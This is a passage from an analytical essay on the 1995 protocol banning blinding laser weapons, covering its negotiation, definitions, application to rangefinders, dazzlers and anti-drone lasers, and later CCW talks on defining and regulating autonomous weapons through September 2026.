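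Austria's proposal to ban transfer also met resistance. Several delegations said they were having enough trouble agreeing on the rule about use. But a transfer ban did not raise the same inspection problem, perhaps because a sale involves a buyer and usually some publicity, as the arms fair in the Philippines had shown. The final wording forbids transfer to "any State or non-State entity", so parties may not supply even each other. A government that wants the weapons has to make them itself or buy them from a country outside the protocol. But the ban covers only weapons that meet the definition in Article 1, so an exporter who described the same device as an anti-sensor laser could dispute that it applied.

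### Precautions in place of a prohibition

The January draft exempted incidental blinding from its conduct rule, but Britain and the United States did not trust the exemption to protect their soldiers from prosecution. Britain said that to rule out any possibility of blindness, it would have to restrict normal laser use, and that this would make other weapons less accurate. Both countries wanted the obligation to fall on the state rather than on individual soldiers.

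The American delegation also rejected the words "method of warfare" as ambiguous. According to Doswald-Beck, the phrase had caused the delegation difficulty in the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and the delegation did not want it in another treaty. Peters finds the objection weak because many treaties use the phrase, including a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that has a section on "methods and means of warfare".

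Germany tried to meet both objections on 29 September with a draft that prohibited ordering the use of laser beams to blind a person permanently. The wording was modelled on the existing ban on ordering that there be no survivors. Some delegations replied that soldiers give orders too, and that intent is hard to prove. The chairman and the ICRC answered that criminal law and the law of war both contain offences that depend on intent. China thought the draft too lenient because it would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

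Bulgaria proposed a rule against using any laser device "as a laser weapon", which would have covered a rangefinder turned on people. On 2 October the chairman added a duty to carry out this rule through training, an idea borrowed from the Pentagon's policy statement. A few delegations still disliked the element of intent, and others thought the text did not forbid blinding clearly enough. The next day's working group dropped the prohibition and instead asked states to instruct their forces to use lasers "in accordance with their normal function" and to keep permanent blindness to a minimum.

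Sweden's objection to the phrase "normal function" led to informal talks that evening, which produced the final Article 2. The term "feasible precautions" apparently came from the Dutch delegation. The article covers every laser system an army uses, whether or not it is a weapon, and requires states to train their forces. Some delegations said informally that its "other practical measures" could include replacing older rangefinders with eye-safe ones.

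How much more Article 2 requires is uncertain, because Protocol IV does not define "feasible". The CCW's later protocol on unexploded munitions defines the same expression as what is "practicable or practicably possible", taking military considerations into account. A commander who urgently needs a laser to measure a target's distance will seldom find it feasible to wait until nobody is looking toward the beam. Like Article 1, Article 2 protects only unenhanced vision, so it does not protect soldiers looking through binoculars.

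### Whether blinding itself is illegal

Doswald-Beck and Peters both conclude that under Article 2 commanders may not order their troops to use lasers to blind people. This seems right for the naked eye, since a state cannot order blinding and also take all feasible precautions to avoid it. At the end of the talks, Mexico went further and said it accepted the protocol because it prohibited deliberate blinding as a means or method of warfare. Ecuador and Iran made similar statements, and France regretted that the text did not include an explicit prohibition. The United States objected to the claim that the protocol prohibited deliberate blinding, so these statements are not an agreed interpretation.

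In a memorandum of 1 November 1995, the US Army's lawyers argued that the conference had not concluded that blinding causes unnecessary suffering, or that it was illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser. On their reading, states had prohibited only mass blinding. Senator Leahy and Representative Evans told Perry that this would make the protocol "meaningless". In his letter of May 1996, Perry agreed with them that laser weapons specifically designed to blind may not be used against individual soldiers either.

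Perry's correction concerned purpose-built weapons and left open whether a soldier may lawfully blind someone on purpose with another kind of laser. The drafting history makes that question harder, because lawyers can point out that states considered a general rule against blinding and did not adopt it. The Army had reasoned this way before, in its 1988 opinion, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*. It took the failure of Sweden's proposals that year as an acknowledgement that anti-personnel lasers were lawful, arguing that if they were already illegal, "no further regulation would be necessary". The argument is weak, because states often write down rules they believe already exist. Still, states that propose a broad rule and settle for a narrow one risk having the rejected rule cited as evidence that the conduct is lawful.

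### Lasers used against optics

Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military laser use. Some delegations questioned the word "legitimate" and were told that it reflected the existence of correct uses of lasers on the battlefield. Doswald-Beck infers that some uses must also be illegitimate. She compares the article with the rule on bombing, under which an army may not attack civilians directly but does not necessarily break the law if it harms some while attacking a military target.

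The words about optical equipment appeared only at the talks on the evening of 3 October, apparently so that certain delegations could accept Article 2. France, for example, had said since January that it needed lasers to detect optical instruments, and in September its president told parliament that it also needed them to neutralise sensors. The wording mattered even more for the American programmes. Human Rights Watch (1995) had listed ten that the military described as means of disrupting optics, from binoculars to infrared sensors, but that also appeared able to blind people.

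How the exemption applies depends on the kind of optics the laser hits. A thermal camera turns light into an electronic picture, so the beam stops at the detector before it can reach the operator's eye. Any blinding of someone nearby is incidental. Binoculars pass the beam to the user's eye. Doswald-Beck therefore argues that blinding the user is "deliberate and direct" and that Article 3 cannot excuse it, and Peters agrees. The 1998 commentary interprets both Doswald-Beck and Peters as rejecting any use of lasers against optics, but Doswald-Beck accepts an attack on a sensor as an attack on equipment.

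Doswald-Beck's argument rules out the exemption in Article 3 but does not show that Article 1 applies. A weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars is not designed to blind unenhanced vision, so it needs no exemption. To bring it under the ban, a critic would have to show that blinding the naked eye was also one of its functions. She concedes that the protocol's wording "appears to exempt the use of lasers against optics", and relies on governments to follow the protocol's general purpose instead.

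### How blind is blind?

The January draft did not define blindness. The United States wanted a precise figure so that states could judge compliance, because lasers often leave a victim with some sight. On the Snellen scale, which measures sharpness of vision, someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a normally sighted person can see from 200. Austria proposed a limit of 20/200, the World Health Organization's limit for "blindness and low vision". The United States proposed 20/400, the organisation's limit for blindness alone, which would have permitted a weapon that left its victims with, for example, 20/300 vision.

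Before the 3 October session, the ICRC brought Professor Marshall, a leading specialist in laser eye injuries, to Vienna. He told delegates that the scale was unsuitable for these injuries. It measures how blurred a person's vision is, and the World Health Organization had based its definitions on its work on cataracts, which cloud the lens. A laser instead destroys patches of the retina. If it destroys the centre, the victim loses sharp vision completely, so measuring blur adds no useful information. The scale also ignores damage to the field of vision, so a person could lose much of the surrounding view and still read the chart.

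Marshall recommended a description of what the victim can no longer do, and Sir John Wilson, a specialist on the definition of blindness, supported him. They suggested "loss of sight that is permanent, seriously disabling and irreparable". A few delegations insisted on adding a number because they thought it necessary for establishing violations, and one said its weapons designers also needed it. Article 4 therefore describes an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of vision and also states that serious disability is "equivalent to" acuity below 20/200. The conference knew that the number fitted badly and listed the field of vision among the issues it might revisit. The Senate committee nevertheless described the definition in 2008 as consistent with widely accepted standards in eye medicine, which is true of the acuity scale but does not answer Marshall's objection.

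The article also requires vision to be measured "using both eyes", so a person who loses one eye and sees well with the other is not permanently blind under the article. The American soldier who lost the sight of his left eye in the Gulf War would probably not have met this definition, though his case was among the best known to the campaigners. Single-eye injuries are likely whenever soldiers look through a telescope or rangefinder with one eye.

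### Where the rules apply

Protocol IV has no article on its scope. Austria wanted the protocol to apply in peace as well as war, and seven states preferred the words "in all circumstances". China suggested copying whatever scope the conference adopted for landmines, which was expected to include civil wars. Delegations agreed, but then the landmine talks broke down, leaving no final wording to copy. The agreement was recorded in a committee report, and no treaty text extended the protocol to civil wars until the CCW was amended in 2001. The American delegation declared in May 1996 that the United States would refrain from using the banned weapons "at all times", but this bound only the United States. For other parties, the rule on use does not clearly cover police forces in peacetime.

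### Four lasers

Applying the text to particular devices shows how much depends on what their designers intended.

| Laser | Is it a weapon? | Designed to blind the naked eye permanently? | Result under Protocol IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank rangefinder | No | No | Lawful, with precautions |
| Dazzler that blinds at close range | Yes | No | Lawful, with precautions |
| Anti-sensor laser aimed at binoculars | Yes | Depends on evidence of its purpose | Disputed |
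| Laser built to kill | Yes | No | Lawful, with precautions |

The rangefinder may well be the most dangerous to eyesight. The 1981 manual for the M1 tank told crews to treat its laser "as a direct-fire weapon" with a hazardous range of 8,000 metres, and never to aim it at people. McCall also reports at least 23 major laser exposure accidents in the American forces by 1984. The device is lawful because its purpose is to measure distance, and Article 1 would still not apply if a crew deliberately used it to blind infantry. A state whose commanders ordered this would break Article 2. A gunner acting alone would break no prohibition in the protocol, provided his army had trained him properly, though Sweden's 1994 draft would have covered his act.

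The dazzler is permitted for a similar reason. It will blind at short range, but its designers intended the temporary effect. The Senate committee applied this reasoning to the dazzlers that American troops used at checkpoints in Iraq to warn approaching drivers. Article 2 still applies, and would presumably require rules about minimum distances. An army would also have trouble arguing that blinding was not one of the device's functions if it chose a power that regularly blinded people at the distances where its soldiers used it. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) complained that lasers intended to attack eyes undermined the protocol's humanitarian aims. Such concerns are hard to answer with a text that defines the banned weapons by permanent injury.

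The same anti-sensor laser can be uncontroversial in one use and disputed in another. It attacks equipment when aimed at a thermal camera, but when aimed at binoculars it can work only by injuring the person using them. Article 1 bans both uses if the laser's designers also meant it to blind the naked eye, and permits both if they did not. Doswald-Beck's argument about Article 3 would matter most if a state admitted that its laser was designed to blind the naked eye but still claimed the Article 3 exemption.

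The blinding laser protocol does not cover a laser built to kill or to burn through a missile's skin, because such a laser is not designed to blind. The Senate committee lists "target destruction" among the legitimate military uses of lasers. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons does not cover such a laser either, even if it burns people, because that protocol applies only to weapons that deliver a burning substance to the target. Only general rules, such as the one against unnecessary suffering, still apply. The laser protocol therefore permits a laser designed to kill soldiers but forbids one designed to blind them, which the sceptics of the ban would have found perverse.

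### A purpose test

The protocol uses only one of the four ways to write a prohibition, the purpose test in Article 1. Article 2 concerns conduct, but it imposes a duty of care on states and does not prohibit any act outright. The 20/200 figure is a measurable threshold, but it applies to the victim's injury, not to the laser. The protocol has no capability test, since the M1 tank's laser rangefinder would fail one.

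This choice left armies free to keep almost every laser they already had and gave them a reason to want the treaty. When President Clinton sent the protocol to the Senate, the State Department's letter in the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997) gave two reasons for ratifying it. The protocol would reduce the risk of blinding lasers spreading, and it "clarifies the legitimacy of other types of battlefield lasers".

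## Laser weapons since the ban

President Clinton sent the protocol to the Senate in 1997, but the United States did not join until January 2009. As far as outsiders can tell, no army had blinding lasers during those years, and none has them now. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, by the legal scholar Crootof (2015), states flatly that no party has ever violated the treaty and that no state has used permanently blinding lasers in war. Nobody seems to have produced good evidence to the contrary. But the claim depends on an absence of reports because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, the protocol has no provisions for declaring stocks, for inspections or for sanctions.

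That absence is better evidence about use than about possession. A blinded soldier goes to a hospital, where an eye doctor can usually recognise a laser burn. Russia and Ukraine, both parties to the protocol, have fought a heavily documented war since 2022, and no pattern of retinal burns among their soldiers has become public. Stockpiled blinding lasers would leave no such trace, and stockpiling them would not break the protocol.

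### Who has accepted the ban

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes* listed 111 parties in November 2025. The most recent was Trinidad and Tobago, which joined in July 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* still showed no later party in August 2026. The number of parties in April 2018 is often given as 109, but a count based on the dates when states joined gives 108. Growth has almost stopped, with only fifteen new parties since the end of 2009.

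All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the laser protocol, as have India, Pakistan and Israel. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates belong to its parent treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but have not accepted the protocol. UNODA lists Iran, North Korea and Syria as outside the convention.

Thirteen parties, including Germany, Canada and Australia, declared that they would observe the protocol in peacetime or in all circumstances, which is more than its text requires. The United States added an understanding that narrows the duty of precaution in Article 2. Under it, a commander's decision is to be judged only on the information reasonably available at the time.

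In December 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court adopted an amendment to the court's statute, listed in the United Nations Treaty Collection, that makes using blinding laser weapons a war crime for states that accept it. The amendment uses the protocol's definition of the weapon, so it does not cover a soldier who blinds someone with an ordinary rangefinder, the case that worried Britain and the United States in Vienna.

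### What became of the weapons of 1995

On 12 October 1995, a week after ordering the Army to stop the LCMS under its new policy, the Pentagon explained the decision at a press briefing, which Doswald-Beck reproduces. Officials said they hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. Perry wanted the United States to lead by "swearing off the development and use of lasers intentionally designed to blind people". This promise went further than the treaty, which leaves development legal.

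John Gresham, an Army project manager, denied that the LCMS was designed to blind. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, he says the weapon "was never intended as an antipersonnel weapon" and was cancelled because of the public stigma of laser weapons and scrutiny from campaigners. He had reason to blame outsiders, but his account does suggest that the Army would otherwise have kept the weapon. The Army kept some of the money to develop the system's ability to detect targets.

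Doswald-Beck took the cancellation as a sign that governments would follow the spirit of the protocol and give up anti-optics lasers generally. That was too hopeful, at least at first, because Army units kept using Stingray, a similar system for armoured vehicles, and reported favourably on it, although its future was uncertain.

The evidence about the Chinese ZM-87 is weaker. In mid-1996 Doswald-Beck wrote that there were "indications" Norinco had withdrawn it from the market, without saying what they were. In 2003 the American military said lasers had hit two of its Apache helicopters near the border between the Koreas, and press reports suggested they came from a ZM-87. The crews were unhurt, and no outsider identified the device. If the reports were right, at least one of the weapons reached a state outside the treaty, though perhaps before China joined in 1998 and accepted its ban on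 transfers.

A later paper from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, *State of the Art and Evolution of High Energy Laser Weapons*, refers to "the open marketing of laser-blinding weapons" in other countries. The paper deserves little weight because it says that a 1980 convention prohibits developing these weapons, whereas the relevant protocol dates from 1995 and does not mention development.

### Dazzlers in Iraq

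American troops in Iraq pointed green dazzlers at drivers who approached checkpoints or convoys and did not slow down. The alternative was often to shoot, so a device that made the driver stop could save lives. The protocol permits dazzlers as long as armies take precautions against blinding people.

Dazzlers still caused accidental injuries. Press reports in 2009 described American soldiers in Iraq injured by their own side's dazzlers, including one who reportedly lost the sight in one eye. Injuries to Iraqi drivers would have been much harder to trace, since few would have seen a military eye doctor. Even a confirmed loss of sight in one eye would not meet the protocol's definition of permanent blindness.

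Designers can reduce the danger. The US Marine Corps later bought dazzlers with a built-in rangefinder that lowers the power when the person in the beam is close. But states have not agreed on a common rule on this. At a 2022 UNODA webinar, Peter Herby, a consultant on humanitarian disarmament, suggested that a CCW review conference could take up dazzling without reopening the protocol.

### Lasers aimed at aircraft and ships

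Since 2018, several governments have accused others of pointing lasers at their crews. In most of these cases, the accusing government is also the main source of evidence.

| Date and place | Accusation | Reported effect | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018, Djibouti | Pentagon: lasers from near a Chinese base hit American aircraft | Minor eye injuries to two airmen | China denied it |
| February 2020, Pacific | US Navy: a Chinese destroyer lased a patrol aircraft | No injury reported | China disputed the account |
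| February 2022, north of Australia | Australia: a Chinese warship lased a patrol aircraft | No injury reported | China denied it |
| February 2023, South China Sea | Philippine Coast Guard: a Chinese ship lased one of its vessels | Crew briefly unable to see | China said it used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer |
| July 2025, Red Sea | Germany: a Chinese warship lased an aircraft on a European Union mission | No injury reported | China denied it |

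The Philippine case is the best documented, because the coast guard published pictures and China acknowledged that its crew had used lasers. The two sides disagreed about the type of device and whether anyone had aimed it at people. In the 2020 case, the Americans said a sensor on the aircraft had recorded a beam the crew could not see. The Djibouti accusation is the only one in the table with a reported eye injury, which the Pentagon called minor.

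These incidents are dangerous because a pilot who cannot see may crash, but they do not show that anyone has used a banned weapon. Dazzlers, rangefinders or powerful commercial pointers could have caused all of them. An opinion column in the Philippine outlet VERA Files called the 2023 incident a breach of Protocol IV, arguing that the protocol prohibits blinding as a method of warfare. Negotiators in Vienna considered that rule but left it out. The two countries were also not at war, and neither is among the thirteen that promised to apply the protocol in peacetime.

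### Lasers that shoot down drones

By 2026 a few armed forces had lasers powerful enough to destroy a drone. The US Navy has one on the destroyer *Preble*, and the US Army has sent smaller ones overseas. South Korea announced in 2024 that it would begin deploying its own. Israel's defence ministry received its first operational Iron Beam system, a laser of about 100 kilowatts, in December 2025.

Progress on laser weapons has been uneven. The US Army has cut its largest laser project to a single prototype, according to Laser Wars' *The Army Is Already Ditching Its Most Powerful Laser Weapon Yet*, which draws on a Congressional Research Service report. The Army no longer plans to field the design and will use the prototype to inform a new joint programme with the Navy.

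Protocol IV permits these weapons because their purpose is to burn through a machine. In one respect they raise fewer problems than older anti-sensor lasers, since a drone carries a camera and no human eye. They can still injure the eyes of bystanders, because most operate slightly above 1,000 nanometres, within the band that the eye focuses onto the retina. If a 50-kilowatt beam misses its drone and spreads to ten metres across before reaching someone, perhaps tens of kilometres farther on, it still delivers more than 600 watts per square metre, ignoring absorption by the air. Laser safety standards allow about 130 watts per square metre for a quarter of a second at that wavelength. A shiny surface on the drone can also reflect part of the beam towards the ground.

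Article 2 requires precautions and training. For an anti-drone laser, this presumably means firing only where the sky behind the target is clear, coordinating with air traffic, giving nearby troops protective eyewear and cutting the beam as soon as it loses the target. The duty protects civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own side. If somebody goes blind despite these measures, Article 3 treats the injury as incidental, provided the military use was legitimate.

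Israel said when it joined that it would apply the protocol to internal armed conflicts as well as wars between states, so its crews also have these duties when fighting armed groups. South Korea never joined, so it has no such duties under the protocol.

A harder case would arise if a crew turned an anti-drone laser on a helicopter, because the beam could blind the pilot well before it damaged the airframe. Article 1 would not apply to a weapon built to burn metal, but a commander's order to blind the pilot by aiming at the cockpit would be hard to defend under Article 2.

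### Why nobody fields blinding lasers

The ban may have restrained states, blinding lasers may never have been worth having, or other lasers may have met the need. These explanations could all be true, and the evidence for each has gaps.

The cancellation of the LCMS is the strongest evidence of restraint. The Pentagon ended the programme, which Arkin valued at $250 million, five weeks after the Army signed a production contract. This was eight days before states adopted the protocol and more than thirteen years before the United States joined it. The policy, the campaign and the wish to lead the negotiations stopped the weapon, since no treaty obligation yet existed. It is still reasonable to credit the ban in a wider sense, because Perry's announcement also backed the negotiations.

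Evidence that laser weapons had low military value dates from before any treaty restricted them. According to Physics Today (1988), the US Army tested a jeep-mounted blinding laser in 1968, but it fired too slowly to be useful in battle. In December 1983 the Army gave up the Close-Combat Laser Assault Weapon, or C-CLAW, which was to sweep a battlefield with low-power beams and blind optical sensors such as tank periscopes 1.6 kilometres away. NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled* reports that C-CLAW apparently lost out when the Army ranked its research projects. Prototypes of Stingray and the hand-held Dazer went to the Gulf War in 1991 but were not used.

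Arkin reports that by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special operations command had all drawn up requirements for small, light laser systems. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later statement that blinding met no ascertainable military requirement. The two can both be true if the services wanted to disrupt optics and did not care much about eyes, but a laser aimed at a soldier's binoculars would also injure the eyes behind them.

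Crootof thinks substitutes mattered, since a dazzler can often achieve the same military objective as a laser that blinds permanently. An episode in Somalia in early 1995 supports her view. Marines shone a laser called the Saber 203 on the chest of a man in a threatening crowd, and people backed away. Permanent injury adds nothing when controlling crowds or stopping cars, but it would add something in battle, where a dazzled enemy recovers.

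Lethal lasers cannot explain why armies did without blinding lasers in 2000 or 2010, because they arrived a quarter of a century after the ban. Even now they are a poor explanation, because most are too large for a soldier to carry and their users want them mainly for shooting down drones. Dazzlers are a better explanation, but armies may have settled on them partly because the ban had ruled out blinding lasers, in which case the popularity of dazzlers is an effect of the ban.

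The absence of blinding laser weapons is probably due mostly to their low military value. The ban seems to have added to the pressure against the one American system that was about to enter production, and it has made reviving such weapons embarrassing for any government. Its rule against transferring them may also have held back states that never joined, such as North Korea and Iran.

Better evidence could change this assessment. The most useful would be internal papers from weapons programmes, especially the legal reviews that many armies carry out before buying a new weapon. If lawyers rejected a weapon under Protocol IV that officers wanted, that would be direct evidence of restraint, while repeated complaints about smoke, weight and range would support the explanation that blinding lasers had little military value. If dazzler specifications from before and after 1995 showed that buyers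 began to demand protection against permanent injury only after the ban, that would suggest the treaty influenced how dazzlers were designed.

Comparing parties with non-parties is a weak test of the ban, because non-parties are mostly poorer or secretive states. The evidence that the ban works would be much stronger if blinding lasers became more useful and armies still did without them. Lasers have become lighter and cheaper since the tripod-mounted ZM-87, and if a small drone could carry one and search for eyes, armies might want blinding lasers more than they did in 1995.

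States could collect some of this evidence themselves, but they have hardly tried. At the 2022 webinar, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that CCW members had not discussed in depth how the protocol operates because they feared reopening negotiations. Their 2025 annual meeting lasted one day and dealt with administrative and procedural decisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meets under shortened format*. Anews reports that procedural disputes at the November 2026 review conference prevented any review of how states were implementing the convention.

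## Autonomous weapons: definitions and talks from 2013 to November 2026

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a preventive ban on autonomous weapons and pointed to the laser protocol as a precedent. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to stop developing such weapons until they had agreed on rules. The CCW's members took up the subject in November 2013, held their first meeting on it the following May, and were still discussing it in November 2026. For most of that time they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, because some proposed definitions cover guns navies have used since 1980 and one covers almost nothing that exists.

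### Four definitions

The US Defense Department published the best-known definition of an autonomous weapon in November 2012, in a directive that it revised in January 2023. A weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

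The ICRC's definition covers much the same weapons, those that can perform the critical functions of selecting and attacking a target without human intervention. In 2021 the organisation said it was worried that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. After a person launches the weapon or switches it on, its sensors look for anything that matches a stored target profile, such as the heat and outline of a tank, and a match triggers the attack. On this view a landmine is a simple autonomous weapon, because the victim's weight sets it off.

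China's definition is far narrower. A working paper it submitted in April 2018 lists five characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings, and its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

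On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, so any weapon with an off switch falls outside it. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon with all five, and the general rule against indiscriminate weapons already forbids such weapons.

In 2013 the British organisation Article 36 began to argue that every attack should be under "meaningful human control", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots adopted the phrase. It concerns how people use a weapon, so it works more like a conduct rule than a description of a device. Article 36 later explained that the user needs predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, and enough time to judge and intervene, and that somebody must be accountable for the result. The United States has resisted the phrase, arguing that a weapon should carry out its commander's intention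 and that closer manual control can make it less accurate. Guided missiles, for instance, usually land closer to the target than shots aimed by hand. But the American alternative, "appropriate" judgement, is at least as vague as "meaningful" control.

### Three weapons

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many navies mount on ships to shoot down missiles in the last seconds of their flight. In its automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and course match a threat. A missile travelling at the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about six seconds, which leaves little time for a sailor to approve each shot. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* mistakenly fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

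The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead inside. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. It can circle for hours until it detects a radar signal of the right type, and then it dives onto the source without anyone approving the attack.

The third weapon is a remotely piloted drone with automatic target recognition. Its software marks possible targets, such as vehicles, in the drone's video feed, and the pilot decides whether to fire.

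The American definition covers the Phalanx and the Harpy, and the drone counts as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon would not ban any of them. Its directive waives the senior review for supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attack by missiles and other equipment. A treaty that banned everything the definition covers would force navies to give up the Phalanx. Some semi-autonomous weapons also differ little from autonomous ones. The directive treats a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its operator can expect only the selected targets to be in view when the seeker switches on. A radar-homing missile fired at a known site would meet that condition, unlike a Harpy that searches for hours.

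The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that attack people, and to limit the rest. It would not ban the gun or the munition either. In a working paper for the expert talks of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting systems "designed or used to target humans directly", which combines a purpose test with a conduct rule. It would restrict other systems to targets that are military objectives by nature. These include incoming missiles and air-defence radars but not an airport's radar, so the Harpy's crew would have to be sure that no civilian radar in the search area sends out a matching signal.

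China's list would ban none of the three. The Phalanx can be switched off. The Harpy comes closest to being banned, since it kills without human supervision, but it attacks only radars and does not learn in flight.

Whether a weapon passes the test of meaningful human control depends on the circumstances. A Phalanx on the open sea with a crew watching would pass, but it might not in a crowded strait. A Harpy launched at a known radar for a short search is more likely to pass than one sent to patrol a province until nightfall. This is also the only one of the four approaches that could cover the remotely piloted drone. A pilot who has three seconds to accept each target the software marks, and no other information about it, technically makes the decision but has hardly any control.

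| Definition | Ship's gun (Phalanx) | Radar-hunting munition (Harpy) | Remotely piloted drone with target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Covered, not banned | Covered, not banned | Not covered |
| ICRC | Covered, allowed within limits | Covered, allowed within limits | Not covered |
| China, 2018 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Meaningful human control | Usually allowed | Depends on area and search time | Usually allowed, unless the pilot only rubber-stamps |

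The Phalanx posed the same kind of problem in these talks as the tank rangefinder had in Vienna, because any definition based on what a weapon can do includes equipment that armed forces already own and will not give up. China avoided the problem with a definition so narrow that it excluded almost everything. Most other governments that wanted a treaty accepted a broad definition and debated which of the weapons it covered should be banned.

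### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The CCW's members held informal meetings of experts each year from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 their Fifth Review Conference created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to every member. China told that conference that it favoured a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, similar to the one on blinding lasers. In April 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. It had just defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would have restricted it very little.

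The expert group first met in November 2017. Two years later the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under these principles, the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review the legality of new weapons, consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and avoid describing the technology as if it were human. The principles were the first text on the subject that every member accepted. They contain no prohibition, and they leave the question of how much human involvement an attack needs to later work.

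### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

By 2021 many governments had turned from a complete ban to what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and put conditions on all the others. The ICRC recommended this approach in 2021. Germany, France and five other European countries did the same in a 2022 paper, which proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

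Almost everyone could accept two tiers in principle, but governments disagreed about which weapons the first tier should prohibit. Some wanted it to cover only weapons that could never be used lawfully. Existing law already forbids those, so the prohibition would add clarity and perhaps some stigma, but no new restriction. In 2023 the United States and several allies, including Britain and Japan, drafted articles of this kind. The ICRC wants the first tier to cover anti-personnel systems as well, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor that matches shapes and heat may not detect the difference. Banning these systems would be a new rule, and armies that want them would have to do without them.

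In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference declined to open treaty negotiations, with the United States, Russia and India among the opponents. In November 2023 the CCW's members agreed a mandate that did not provide for negotiations either. They told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", taking account of the CCW's existing protocols. The experts had until 2026 and met for ten days a year.

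Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a single document that he revised after each round. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) names 39 member states and three observers, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, that thought the document was good enough to negotiate from. According to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025), they said they were ready to begin negotiations. The definition was still not settled, however. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegations spent the last day of that session on new wording from the ICRC about critical functions.

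The December 2025 version of the experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, since nothing counted as agreed until everything was. It would have prohibited using a system whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". States would have refrained from making, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. This goes further than the laser protocol, which does not restrict production or stockpiling. The text also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under its proposals, commanders should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks. A system should not be able to change its own mission significantly through machine learning while in use, and its users should be able to switch it off in time.

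### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The last session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. The chairman stopped the clock that evening, a diplomatic fiction that let the meeting run past its deadline, and the experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. The definition excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

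Before the group adopted the report, the chairman put his understanding of this paragraph on the record. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said that the definition "does not turn on the purpose for which a system was designed". The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The definition depends instead on what a system can do. An attack falls outside it if people name a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. The chairman closed a possible loophole in this exclusion by adding that a system is still autonomous if people name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it. The exclusion closely resembles the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which also depends on a person having selected specific groups of targets.

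The experts defined the weapons by what they can do, whereas the negotiators in Vienna had used a test of purpose. A maker therefore cannot escape the experts' definition by describing its product differently. The definition clearly covers a Harpy sent to look for any radar of a given type. It seems to cover a Phalanx too, since a Phalanx can kill the crew of an aircraft. It does not cover a remotely piloted drone that cannot attack by itself. If the drone's software includes a mode in which it can, the chairman's reading would bring the drone under the definition even when the pilot leaves that mode off, and a software update could bring in a whole fleet at once.

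States could probably accept such a broad definition because the text does not forbid a weapon merely for meeting it. The report requires control and human judgement, and 日本時事新聞 lists measures much like those in the December draft, including limits on target types, duration and area, and safeguards against operators trusting the machine too readily. But supporters of a treaty lost a good deal in the final hours. References to design and development disappeared, as did ethical considerations and the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the deletions. The remaining duties refer only to the law of war, no longer to international law as a whole. The ICRC complained that the experts had merely confirmed general principles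 and had left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for it.

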